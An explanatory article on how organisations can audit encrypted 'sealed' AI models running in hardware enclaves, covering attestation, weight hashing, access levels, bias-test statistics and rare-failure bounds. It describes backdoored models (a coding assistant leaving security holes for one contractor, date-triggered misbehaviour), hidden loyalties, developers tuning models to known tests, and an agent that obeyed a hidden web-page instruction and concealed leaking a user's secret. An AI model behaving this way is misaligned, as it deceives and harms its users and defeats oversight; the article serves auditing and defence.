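# Auditing a sealed AI model for backdoors and hidden behavior without seeing its weights

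## What a sealed model is and what its recipient can see

A sealed model is an AI model that its developer delivers encrypted and that runs only inside protected hardware. The recipient is the organisation that uses the model, running it on machines the organisation owns or rents. The recipient can question the model and read its answers, but cannot read or copy the model itself.

Developers keep their best models on their own servers because anyone who holds a copy can use it, alter it or pass it on. Banks and ministries do not want to send confidential documents to those servers. Sealed delivery addresses both concerns: the developer sends the model to where the data is kept but gives nobody a readable copy. This makes the model harder for the recipient to check, because the recipient has to judge from the outside whether it carries a bias, an implanted fault or an undisclosed aim.

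Sealed delivery has only recently become a product. An early proof of concept, described in Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute*, ran a single medical model, COVIDNet, on a protected Intel processor. On 27 August 2025, Google made its Gemini models generally available in customers' own data centres in an air-gapped version, with no connection to the outside, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). The chip maker NVIDIA announced that its hardware would protect the models and the data in Google's on-premises offering. NVIDIA now also publishes a blueprint for other developers of proprietary models. On 21 October 2026 it launched Confidential Bare Metal, which extends the same kind of protection to whole dedicated servers at cloud firms and in companies' own data centres, according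 to the Chinese portal Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026).

### Weights, activations and why the model needs an enclave

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed order of calculation, called the architecture. The largest models have from hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design study by the security firm Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Training sets the weights by adjusting them a little at a time until the model's output improves. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, which changes the weights and therefore the model's behavior. To answer a question, the computer turns it into numbers and multiplies these through layer after layer of weights. The intermediate results, called activations, exist only while the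 computer works on the answer.

An inspector who has a model's weights can compute with them, which means watching the activations, changing a few numbers to see what happens, or fine-tuning a copy. Nobody can read the weights like program code and find the line that makes the model favour one answer over another.

The model has to be decrypted on the recipient's premises to run, because the multiplication uses the unencrypted numbers. Methods for calculating directly on encrypted data exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged them too immature for models of this size. The developer therefore has to make sure that only an approved program can decrypt the model.

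A model can be sealed in an enclave, also known as a trusted execution environment, which is a hardware-isolated area whose memory the machine's owner is not meant to be able to read or alter. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that the hardware encrypts data before it goes into memory and decrypts it only when a computation needs it, so the protection should hold even if an attacker controls the operating system. Enclaves also switch off the debugging tools that an administrator could otherwise use to watch a program work. Large models run mostly on graphics chips (GPUs), so the protected area must include them too. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists three generations of its chips that support this, and NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* reports that they run at 98% of the speed of an unprotected system. If that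 figure holds for large models in daily use, the slowdown is no great obstacle to sealing.

### A sealed delivery, step by step

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* sets out the sequence for a model that runs in a customer's data centre. Slightly condensed, it goes like this:

1. The developer builds the program that will load and run the model, packs it into an image of a complete virtual machine, and signs the image. It encrypts the weights. It also writes a policy that specifies which program, on which hardware and with which settings, may receive the decryption key. Key and policy go into a key server, which in this design stands on the recipient's premises.
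2. The recipient, or the firm that operates its machines, prepares the hardware and starts the image. The enclave now contains a running program and no readable model.
3. A checking service, the verifier, sends a fresh random number. The processor and the GPU return signed evidence of what they are running, with the random number included so that nobody can replay an old report. The evidence consists largely of hashes, short fingerprints that come out differently if even one bit of the program changes. This signed hardware report of exactly which software was loaded is the attestation.
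4. The verifier compares the evidence with the values that the developer approved. Unexpected firmware, a disabled security feature or an unapproved GPU state all lead to rejection.
5. The key server sends the key into the enclave. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's version, the attestation carries a one-time public key. The server encrypts the model key with it, and only the enclave that made the report can open the result.
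6. The program decrypts the weights inside protected memory and begins to accept queries.

From then on, the recipient sends text in and gets text out. The settings in NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* disable remote login to the virtual machine and provide no root shell, the command line an administrator would normally use to control everything on it. The recipient can't see the model's activations (its intermediate results) either, because NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* requires every component that handles unencrypted weights or intermediate results to run inside the attested boundary.

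### Who has to trust whom

The developer has to trust the hardware vendor. The hardware signs every attestation with a secret key, and anyone who stole that key could forge attestations and collect model keys. The developer also has to trust whoever administers the key server. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* states that the design does not protect against a compromised key administrator, a physical attack on the machine, or a side channel (an information leak through something incidental, such as timing).

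The recipient relies on the same vendor, and also on the developer, for both the model and the program around it. NVIDIA lists a malicious image from the developer among the dangers its blueprint does not cover. The parties can check the program, though the two designs differ on how thoroughly. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want it to be a generic loader that contains no secrets, with source code that all parties may audit. They would also like every party to be able to build it independently and get an identical file, since a party that controls the build alone could slip something in. NVIDIA's blueprint requires less. It packages the program as an encrypted image and has the parties agree on signatures and measurements, without unrestricted review of each other's code, but adds that high-assurance deployments may still call for source review. A recipient who accepts the minimum knows the program's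 fingerprint but has not read its code. The open loader is clearly better for anyone who plans an audit, and the time to ask for it is before signing an agreement.

For the model there is no such remedy, since withholding the weights is the purpose of the whole arrangement.

The hardware vendor has less at stake, because it owns neither the weights nor the queries. A regulator is the least involved. NVIDIA's table of responsibilities lists seven parties, from the developer to the end user, but no auditor or regulator. Unless a regulator gets access to a running copy, it has to rely on the recipient's or the developer's account of what the tests found, and on the vendor's signature as evidence that the tested model is the one in use.

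The signed attestation report shows that a particular program started on a genuine chip with particular settings. Because a generic loader can run many different models, the report identifies the weights only if the loader also hashes the weights file and includes the result, or if the design ties the program to one file in some other way. Even then, the recipient learns only that today's file is the one it tested last week, not how that file behaves. A developer who had trained a hidden rule into the model would encrypt it, register its hash and pass every check, as would an honest developer whose training data someone else had poisoned.

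The word "attestation" adds to the confusion. RAND's page uses it for assurances about a model's performance, fairness and robustness, but a hardware attestation report contains no such assurances.

### What the weights might hide

The most familiar fault is ordinary bias, which affects everyday inputs and is usually unintended. A model that screens job applications, for example, might score women slightly lower than men with the same record. Because the bias is always present, a tester with enough matched pairs of applications has a fair chance of finding it.

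A backdoor is a rule implanted in a model that leaves its behavior normal until a particular condition, called the trigger, appears in its input. What the model does once triggered is called the payload. For example, a coding assistant might write sound code for everyone except a particular defence contractor. The trigger is the contractor's name in the project files, and the payload is leaving a security hole in the code. A trigger could also be a rare phrase, a writing style or a situation. A tester who never types the contractor's name will see only the assistant's normal behavior.

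A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition to advance the interests of a particular person, organization or state, called the principal. For example, a model that helps a ministry compare tenders could favor one supplier whenever the bids are so close that nobody would question the choice. The behavior depends on the model's judgment about when the principal would benefit and does not need a single password to trigger it, so a search for one odd phrase may find nothing.

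These categories overlap in practice. Someone can plant a bias on purpose, and a backdoor can switch a loyalty on.

### Levels of access

How much of this a tester can find depends on what they have access to. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. Black-box access lets a tester only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access covers the weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune the model. (Gradients are numbers that show which small change to a weight or an input would make a given output more likely.) Grey-box access is anything between the two. Outside-the-box access covers training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

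Testers can have different levels of access to a sealed model. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the program picks one. Some interfaces return only the chosen text, while others also return the probabilities. A chat interface wraps each question in hidden markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. With raw text completion, the tester supplies the whole text, with or without the markers, and can therefore write the first words of the answer and see how the model continues.

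| Access | What the tester can do | What it makes possible | Does the recipient have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Send a prompt and read the answer | Test sets, hand-written attacks, automated trial and error | Yes |
| Token probabilities | See how likely each next token was | Searches that follow small shifts in probability | If the interface returns them |
| Start of the answer, raw completion | Write the first words of the answer, or drop the chat format | Tests of how the model continues text outside its usual role | If the interface allows it |
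| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen examples | A search for dormant abilities | Only if the developer offers it inside the enclave |
| Activations and gradients | Read or change intermediate results; compute which inputs would raise a given output | Study of internal mechanisms, much more efficient attacks | No |
| Full weights | Copy the model and run anything on it | All of the above, without supervision | No |
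| Outside-the-box records | Read training data, code, documentation and internal test results | Tracing a fault to its source, better-aimed tests | Only what the contract grants |

The first two levels and the last four follow Casper and colleagues, who do not list control over the start of the answer separately. It has its own line here because this control, like access to token probabilities, depends on how the developer wrote the program inside the enclave, and encryption does not prevent it. A developer could offer both and still keep the weights sealed, so a recipient can reasonably bargain for them.

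Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, in which an auditor can run any computation on the model but cannot copy its parameters, and audits inside an enclave build on that idea. They mainly argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, which matters for recipients because they get roughly that level of access.

### Compared with an ordinary API customer

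Most organisations that use a leading model reach it through an API, which lets their software send queries to the developer's servers. These customers see text and perhaps probabilities, which is about as much as the recipient of a sealed model sees. The recipient's advantage is that it controls the model's surroundings.

Privacy probably matters most. A developer who offers a model through an API receives every test question. Casper and colleagues warn that developers who know the tests can adjust the model's answers on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. Under NVIDIA's blueprint, the developer sees neither the inputs nor the outputs, so the recipient can keep its test questions to itself. The developer's program could still log queries inside the enclave, and NVIDIA does not list such logging among the things its design prevents. But the recipient controls the network and can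 stop those logs from leaving the building.

The recipient may also be able to test as fast as its hardware allows. API customers typically pay by volume and run into rate limits, which makes it hard to find a behavior that might appear once in a million queries. A sealed file also stays the same until somebody replaces it, whereas a developer can change the model behind an API overnight. A recipient that controls the clock and the network can show the model a date two years ahead, or a simulated internet, and see whether its behavior changes.

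The contract determines how much of this freedom the recipient keeps. In Mithril Security's proof of concept, the enclave contacted the developer's server before every query to check that the user still had budget left. Once the budget ran out, the user had to ask for more. If the developer shut its server down, the model stopped working. Under those terms, a recipient could hardly run a large test campaign without the developer noticing the volume, and the developer could end it at any time. The terms also differ between Google's two versions. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes the air-gapped version as fully disconnected and running on hardware that Google supplies, and the connected version as running on the customer's hardware with a software lifecycle that Google manages. Before testing the connected version, a customer would want to know when Google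 may change the model.

According to NVIDIA's table, even on the best terms the recipient cannot see the unencrypted weights, the keys or the "model internals", even if it owns the machine. In one respect, it may be worse off than an API customer. A popular public model has many users, and some of them publicly report odd behavior. If a developer prepares a sealed model for a single ministry, the ministry's own testers may be the only outsiders who examine it.

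## Fixing the version, the settings and the interface before testing

A test result applies to the model that the tester queried, with the settings it had at the time. If the developer later ships a new weight file, or somebody rewrites the system prompt (the instructions that the software puts before every question), the result may no longer hold. So the recipient needs to know exactly which version and settings it is testing, and how it will recognise them later, before it sends the first query. It should also write the interface it needs into the contract, because it will have less leverage after signing.

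### Tying the weight file to the attestation report

An attestation report does not cover the weights by default, because the program loads them from disk after the processor has measured the enclave. Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs models in enclaves, closes this gap by putting the expected hash into something that the processor does measure:

1. A tool splits the weight file into blocks of 4 kilobytes and hashes each one. It then hashes groups of these hashes, and so on, until a single root hash of 32 bytes remains. A change to any bit of the file changes the root.
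2. The root hash goes into the start-up settings of the enclave's operating system, which are part of the hardware measurement.
3. Whenever the model server reads a block from disk, the operating system checks the block against the root hash. If they don't match, the read fails.

The attestation report then shows that the enclave can load only the weights with that root hash. Preparing a 554-gigabyte model took 13 minutes and 25 seconds, and is needed only once. Loading from a fast disk takes about 80% longer, but the model runs at full speed afterwards. The method also works for secret weights, since the developer can encrypt the file and publish only the root hash.

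Besides the weights, the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, and the configuration file, which sets things like the maximum length of a conversation, can also change the answers. Tinfoil's tool packs the configuration together with the weights, so the root hash covers both. The signing format of OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, lists the hash of every file in one signed document. A contract can easily refer to this list, but a signature check alone is weaker protection, because someone who controls the disk could alter the files after the check.

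The recipient can now write down the hash on the day of the test and reject any later report that contains a different one. Trzupek's *From Trust Assumptions to Trust Evidence* gives the example of a diagnostic model in an MRI scanner, where a regulator compares the hash in the attestation with the hash of the version it cleared. Trzupek adds that the industry still lacks standard formats for reference values for weights, so for now the parties have to agree on their own format.

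Software should make the comparison, not a person. Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* describes a client program that checks the attestation on every connection and sends nothing if the check fails. The green shield in Cohere's app, by contrast, only displays a status.

### From a fingerprint to a tested property

Anyone can download a public model, hash it and study how it behaves. The recipient of a sealed model gets the expected hash from the developer and can confirm only that whatever is running matches it.

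*Attestable Audit* (Imamura, October 2026) proposed linking the hash to a tested property, an approach known as property-based attestation. The design assumes that the developer may cheat, for instance by presenting a certificate for a different file. It works in two stages for a proprietary language model.

Before delivery, an auditing program whose code is public runs in an enclave with a GPU. It reads the secret weight file, computes the file's hash and runs a set of tests. The enclave then signs a report that links the hash to the test settings and results and serves as a certificate.

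An open-source server runs the model at the recipient's site. The recipient can read the server's code, build it, and work out which measurement the hardware should report. As the server loads the proprietary weights, it hashes them and adds the hash to the attestation evidence. The recipient can trust this hash because they have checked the code that computes it. If the hash matches the one in the certificate, the model in use is the one that produced the certified results.

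The open-source server is useful even without the developer's certificate, because the recipient can tie its own test results to the hash in the same way. If the server's code were secret, the recipient would have to trust the developer not to report the hash of one file and load another. NVIDIA's blueprint does not require open code, but it lists vLLM, a widely used open-source server, among the programs that can run inside the enclave, so a recipient can reasonably ask for an open-source server.

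Imamura warns that a developer can run many audits and show only the favourable ones, so the recipient should prescribe the test settings rather than accept whatever certificate it receives. Imamura also notes that if the hardware vendor revokes a vulnerable version of its platform, certificates issued on that version lapse and the developer has to repeat the audit. In the TEE.fail attack, researchers with physical access to the hardware extracted the signing keys of current enclaves using equipment costing under $1,000, so Imamura wants a neutral party to host the auditing machine. The same attack should make a regulator cautious about attestation reports from a machine that the recipient owns.

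The proposal is also largely untested for auditing AI models. Imamura's prototype ran a security scanner on Python code in an Intel enclave and did not audit any model weights.

### Changes that leave the base file alone

The recipient can easily notice a new version of the weights, because the hash changes, but it may not be able to keep using the old one. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* lets the developer control when old model keys are retired. A developer could therefore retire the version the recipient has tested and leave only an untested one. The contract should require the developer to keep the old key valid until the recipient has finished testing the replacement.

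Other changes don't alter the base file's hash. An adapter, a small file of extra fine-tuned weights that the server applies on top of the base model, can change behavior as much as a new version can. The developer's program may also add a system prompt that the recipient never sees, and one sentence in it could make the model favor a certain supplier. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a design that hashes the base model and the adapter together at start-up and produces an attestation tying each output to the model, the inputs and the system prompt.

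Tools such as web search bring in text that nobody has tested. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a user gave an AI agent a secret and told the agent not to disclose it. Later the user asked for a café's opening hours. The web page the agent fetched contained a hidden instruction to send the secret to an outside address, and the agent obeyed without mentioning this in its answer. Testing the same model without web access would not have revealed this risk.

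Filters that block unsafe questions or answers are separate software and can be switched off or replaced. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that attests, for each answer, that a particular open-source filter ran. Running in the enclave made responses and filtering 25% to 38% slower. The attestation doesn't cover the filter's quality, and one filter in the experiments caught only 54% of unsafe messages. A malicious developer could also study the filter's open code and find ways past it.

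A single hash covering all these parts would be simplest. Tinfoil already does something close to this by listing the model's root hash and the surrounding software packages in a configuration file, then putting that file's hash into the measured start-up settings. A recipient could ask for the list to also include the system prompt, adapters, filters and permitted tools. The hash would then fix which tools the model may use, but not what they return, such as the contents of a web page, which could change later.

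### Checking that fine-tuning followed the contract

If the developer fine-tunes the model on the recipient's data, a hash of the finished file does not show how the developer made it. The developer could have trained for fewer rounds than it billed for, started from a cheaper model, or added poisoned examples. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, a system that lets the recipient check the fine-tuning without seeing the weights.

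Training runs data through the model's layers in many steps. AFTUNE divides this work into blocks, each covering a few neighbouring layers over a few steps. The developer saves the numbers that enter and leave each block, and commits to them by sending the client their hashes. Afterwards the client picks some blocks to check. An enclave loads each chosen block, confirms that the saved numbers match the hashes, repeats the calculation and compares the results. Each block's output is the next block's input, so the checks form a chain that starts from the client's own training data and a hash of the base model that the developer published before the contract.

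The client doesn't have to check everything, because the developer can't know in advance which blocks it will pick. Suppose the developer has tampered with 100 of 1,000 blocks and the client checks ten at random. The chance of missing all the tampering is about 0.9^10, or 35%, so the client catches it 65% of the time. In general, checking a fraction p of the blocks exposes tampering in k blocks with a probability of about 1 − (1 − p)^k. Tampering confined to a few blocks is therefore hard to catch, as the authors' calculations for a model with 8 billion weights show:

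| What the developer did | What the client checked | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped a quarter of the training steps | 5% of blocks, at random | 87.3% |
| Poisoned 10% of the training samples | 20% of blocks, at random | 35.9% |
| Poisoned 10% of the training samples | 10% of the blocks that take in data | 97.8% |
| Altered 10% of the weights at a single step | 50% of blocks, at random | 50.0% |

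On two language models, with 8 and 14 billion weights, AFTUNE made full fine-tuning 11% to 36% slower. The developer had to store 131 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training samples, and checking one block took between 21 seconds and about two minutes. For LoRA, a less demanding method that trains only an adapter, the slowdown was 13% to 17%. These demands seem acceptable for a contract of any importance, though leading models are far larger than the ones tested.

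AFTUNE can also check individual answers, but this reduces speed by 4% to 15%. The check requires 32-bit calculations, because rounding errors in the 16-bit format that large models commonly use were big enough to hide deliberate manipulation. This check is less necessary for a sealed model, which already runs inside an attested program.

The larger limitation is that AFTUNE assumes the published base model is trustworthy. Jin, Zhang and colleagues argue that a developer can't have rigged that file against a particular client before there was a contract. But the developer could have planted a backdoor that works against every customer, or against a ministry whose order it was expecting. AFTUNE would still certify that the fine-tuning was honest, because it doesn't check the base model for backdoors.

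### Interface features to negotiate

The most basic request is for unlimited queries, because a query budget like the one in Mithril Security's proof of concept would cut short any search for rare behavior.

Testers need far fewer queries to measure small biases if they can see token probabilities. Suppose a model has a 62% probability of calling a patient's case urgent if the letter describes a man, and 60% if the same letter describes a woman. A tester who sees only the chosen text needs more than 9,000 answers to each version to detect that gap reliably (with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power). A tester who sees the probabilities needs only two queries. Seeing the probabilities helps less if the model writes out its reasoning first, because the final probability then depends on what reasoning it produced.

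Writing the start of the model's answer helps testers look for knowledge or aims that the model would not reveal unprompted. For example, a tester could write the beginning of an admission and let the model continue. With raw completion, the tester can supply half a memo or an unfinished list and see whether the model adds content that its usual role as an assistant would suppress, or repeats pieces of its training data.

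A fixed random seed makes the program draw the same random numbers each time, which helps a tester reproduce a strange answer and show it to the developer or a regulator. The seed may not be enough, because some GPU calculations give slightly different results from run to run, and changes in hardware or software can also alter the results. The recipient should therefore ask for a repeatable mode and a record of the hardware and software versions.

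Developers have reason to resist some of this, because detailed outputs help anyone training a copy of the model. *Frontier Model Extraction/Distillation* (2026), a draft proposal for an internet standard, lists logits, the raw scores behind the token probabilities, among the information that may need stricter protection than ordinary answers. A test mode open only to named staff would be a sensible compromise. It would have to use the same weight file, and testers should repeat some queries through the ordinary interface in case the system behaves differently there.

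### A checklist for a hospital

Imagine a hospital that is buying a sealed model to sort referral letters by urgency. It could proceed as follows:

1. **Identify the files.** The contract lists the hashes of the weights, tokenizer, configuration and any adapter.
2. **Check the server.** The hospital's contractor reads and builds the open-source server, and confirms that it adds the weight hash to the attestation evidence.
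3. **Write down the settings.** The record includes the full system prompt, the conversation length, the number format, the filter version and the permitted tools.
4. **Try to break the seal.** The contractor changes one byte of the weight file and tries to load it. It also tries a modified system image, a GPU with its protection switched off and expired certificates, three cases from NVIDIA's own test template. The model must refuse to start every time.
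5. **Open the test mode.** Staff confirm that probabilities, answer openings, raw completion and repeatable runs all work, and that no query counter is running.
6. **Test the model twice.** One round uses the bare model and the other uses the complete system, since a filter can mask a fault in the model and a tool can introduce a new one.
7. **Keep the evidence together.** Each result goes on file with its prompt, seed, settings and attestation report.
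8. **Plan for a failed check.** The software compares hashes at start-up, and not while a doctor is waiting for an answer. If they differ, staff sort the letters by hand.
9. **Agree what triggers a retest.** New weights or a new adapter require every test again. A new prompt, filter or tool requires the complete-system tests, and a driver update requires a short comparison with stored answers. The old version stays available until the new one has passed.

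## How many queries are needed and what a clean result shows

Queries work well for measuring a model's average behavior on a known kind of input, such as a hospital's referral letters, and a tester can plan that measurement with ordinary statistics. They are much less useful for finding out whether any input makes the model behave terribly, where the same statistics mostly show how little a clean test rules out.

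### Measuring an average difference

In a bias audit, the tester writes pairs of prompts that differ in one attribute and compares the answers. Suppose the hospital's model marks 50% of men's letters as urgent and 55% of otherwise identical women's letters. To work out how many letters it takes to notice this, the tester first accepts two risks of error. A significance level of 5% means that an unbiased model will cause a false alarm one time in twenty. A power of 80% means that the test will detect a real gap of this size four times in five. The number of prompts needed in each group is then about

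n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to the two risks. For 50% and 55%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560 letters per group. A slightly longer formula in the medical guide *Statistical primer* gives 1,565. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of letters. Telling 50% from 51% takes about 39,000 letters per group.

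The formula treats the two groups as unrelated, so it overstates how many queries a well-matched audit needs. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models pairs of fictitious job applicants with the same education, work history, age and gender. One applicant in each pair had a name typical of Black Americans and the other a name typical of White Americans. Each model played a hiring manager and judged 24,024 pairs, saying yes or no to calling each applicant.

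GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, treated both applicants alike in about 94% of 24,024 pairs. In the other 1,396 pairs, it chose only the White-sounding name 953 times and only the Black-sounding name 443 times. The gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. McNemar's test checks whether a fair coin could plausibly have produced this split. Its statistic is (|953 − 443| − 1)² / 1,396, or about 186, and anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Because the answers differed in so few pairs, about 1,000 pairs would have been enough to detect a gap of this size with 80% power. Two unmatched groups would have needed about 8,700 prompts each if the model gave a positive answer half the time.

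None of the 13 newer models significantly favored White-sounding names. Several leaned the other way, most strongly Llama-3.1-8B, by 3.01 points.

Gao and colleagues also made two corrections that a recipient should copy. They recalculated the margins of error by resampling whole job postings, because each posting appeared in four pairs and the pairs were therefore not fully independent. They also divided the 5% significance threshold by 14, because running 14 tests can produce false alarms by chance. After this correction, two of the race results were no longer significant. A recipient that tests one model for bias by sex, age, race and postcode faces the same risk of false alarms.

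### An average holds only for the inputs sampled

The wording around the attribute can change the result. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that some models favored non-White candidates when the job ad used inclusive language, and that ads stressing cultural fit disadvantaged them. An audit that mixed both kinds of ad could find an average gap near zero and miss both effects.

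The results also depend on how the tester signals the attribute. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reviews earlier audits. In one, Tonneau and colleagues used 14.8 million prompts and found that different cues for the same group could change both the size and direction of the measured bias. In another, Vohra and Ravikiran varied only the names in hiring, lending and medical cases, and none of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction. Whether they asked the model to rate or rank applicants mattered about as much as the names did.

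Audits of political slant usually have to compare whole essays. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test using 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, with each pair seeking help from opposing political perspectives. A grading model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged whether the two answers were equally thorough and well supported. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic used one of its own models to grade its own models, but GPT-5 agreed with that grader on 92% of the pairs it checked. Some models ran with their usual system prompts and others with none. The few points between the top four therefore mean little, but Llama 4's low score is harder to attribute to the grader or the prompts.

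A model's answers can depend even more on who seems to be asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models standard political questionnaires and collected 30,990 answers. On 500 strongly partisan questions, the models' answers were closer to those of Democratic voters 70% to 77% of the time. When the prompt introduced the asker as a conservative Republican, that share fell to between 14% and 43%. Törnberg and Schimmel also asked the models who was probably sending the plain questionnaire, and 94% of the answers named a researcher, a pollster or an academic. A bare questionnaire may therefore measure how a model answers testers, and the model may answer a civil servant drafting a speech differently.

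A model's measured neutrality also changes with the language of the prompt, according to *Clash of Languages* (2026). A ministry in Helsinki should test in Finnish and Swedish, using requests like those its staff write.

### What a clean run rules out

Now suppose the tester is looking for something that should never happen, such as the model revealing another patient's name, and sends n queries without seeing it once. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent queries all come out clean is (1 − p)^n. With 95% confidence, the tester can rule out any rate that would make a clean run less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that is still possible:

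p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the 95% confidence bound is very close to 3/n, and the 99% bound is about 4.6/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that drug regulators apply the 3/n rule to side effects that no patient in a trial suffered, and warns that there may still be a risk even when no cases are seen.

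A million clean queries still allow a failure rate of up to three in a million, or about 3,000 failures in a billion uses. Lowering that limit to one in a billion takes three billion clean queries. At 100 queries a second, a million queries would take under three hours and three billion would take almost a year.

The bound also assumes that the queries are independent and that the tester recognises every failure. A million prompts built from 1,000 templates may provide only as much evidence as a far smaller number of independent prompts. If an automated judge misses half the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n.

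Testers should also send the same prompt many times, because a model normally picks its words partly at random. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models that their developers had trained to refuse. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked the most probable next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With random sampling and 10,000 tries per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

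Harmless-looking changes in wording also had large effects. In one case, a paraphrase raised the Phi-4 model's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. A clean result for one phrasing is therefore weak evidence that the model will respond safely to another.

### Estimating failures too rare to see

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) explains that when a behavior is much rarer than 1/n, n random queries almost always show zero cases, so a tester cannot tell a rate of 10^−10 from one of 10^−20. Several newer methods are designed to get more information from each query.

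Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use test prompts to forecast bad behavior that may not have appeared in testing. They estimate the probability p that each test prompt produces the behavior, which may be small but is rarely exactly zero, and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). Under fairly general conditions, the highest score rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fit this line to the ten highest-scoring test prompts and extend it to the number of prompts expected in use. The forecast assumes that the test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution.

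Most of the experiments calculated p, the chance that a given prompt gets a bad answer, from token probabilities. A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku estimated p using only queries, by sending each of 10,000 prompts at least 100 times and counting the bad answers. A recipient of a sealed model could do the same.

Angell and colleagues alter the model's activations to make it more likely to give harmful answers, then sample from this altered version. To correct for this change, they weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This method, called importance sampling, needs access to the weights. They suggest that future versions might need only token probabilities and control over the start of the answer, which is another reason for a recipient to ask for both.

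*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that leaves the model unchanged and starts many answers at once. The method pauses them at intervals, copies the unfinished answers that seem to be heading toward a failure, and drops some of the ordinary ones. Each surviving answer carries a weight that keeps the final estimate correct on average. The best version uses the model's activations to choose which answers to copy. A simpler version scores only the text written so far, so a recipient could run it if the interface lets testers continue an unfinished answer.

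In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) study a different problem, which is how often random inputs from a known source make a model produce one particular token. Their method searches among possible activations. The methods they compared it with search texts directly, and these often found no triggering input and returned an estimate of zero.

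| Method | Access needed | Test | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues, token probabilities | Probabilities for a text the tester supplies | Worst of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, forecast from 100 to 1,000 | Within a factor of ten 72% of the time; too low 34% of the time |
| Jones and colleagues, repeated queries | Text only | Same kind of forecast on one model | Off by a factor of about 1.5 on average |
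| Angell and colleagues | Weights | Harmful answers to a given prompt | Generally matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples |
| Liu and colleagues, using activations | Activations | An event with a rate of about 1.2 in 100,000 | Average of 40 runs off by 1% to 4%, but the spread between runs exceeded the rate itself |
| Liu and colleagues, using text alone | Control over the start of the answer | Same event | Average off by 50%; less efficient than plain sampling |
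| Parulekar and Liu | Activations | Rates from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion, on models with one to four layers | Less bias than the best earlier method, but more scatter |

The forecast from repeated queries is the most useful of these for a recipient. Its small error comes from a limited experiment on behaviors that were not especially rare, so it may be less accurate for one-in-a-billion events. The text-only version of the method by Liu and colleagues did better on harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, with errors of 32% to 61%, but those failures occurred at rates between 0.25% and 4%, which plain sampling can measure with a few thousand queries.

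### Why the bound fails against an implanted trigger

These figures apply only to inputs like those the tester sampled. That is often good enough for accidental faults. For example, a hospital can test a model on its past letters, and next month's letters will be much like them. But someone who implants a backdoor chooses the trigger, and will choose one that testers are unlikely to send.

A tester could give a million programming tasks from public collections to the coding assistant that leaves security holes in one contractor's code. If none of the tasks mentions the contractor and the tester finds no planted holes, the bound on the failure rate is three in a million. But if 2% of the ministry's real requests concern that contractor's projects, and the backdoor always works, the actual rate is 20,000 in a million. The bound is correct for the public tasks but does not apply to the ministry's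 requests.

Testing on the ministry's own past requests would probably expose this backdoor, but not one whose trigger never comes up in ordinary work, such as a secret phrase that an attacker sends once the model is in service. The trigger can also be a date. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built roughly 800 backdoored models to test detection methods. Some behave normally when the prompt gives the year as 2026 and misbehave when it gives 2027.

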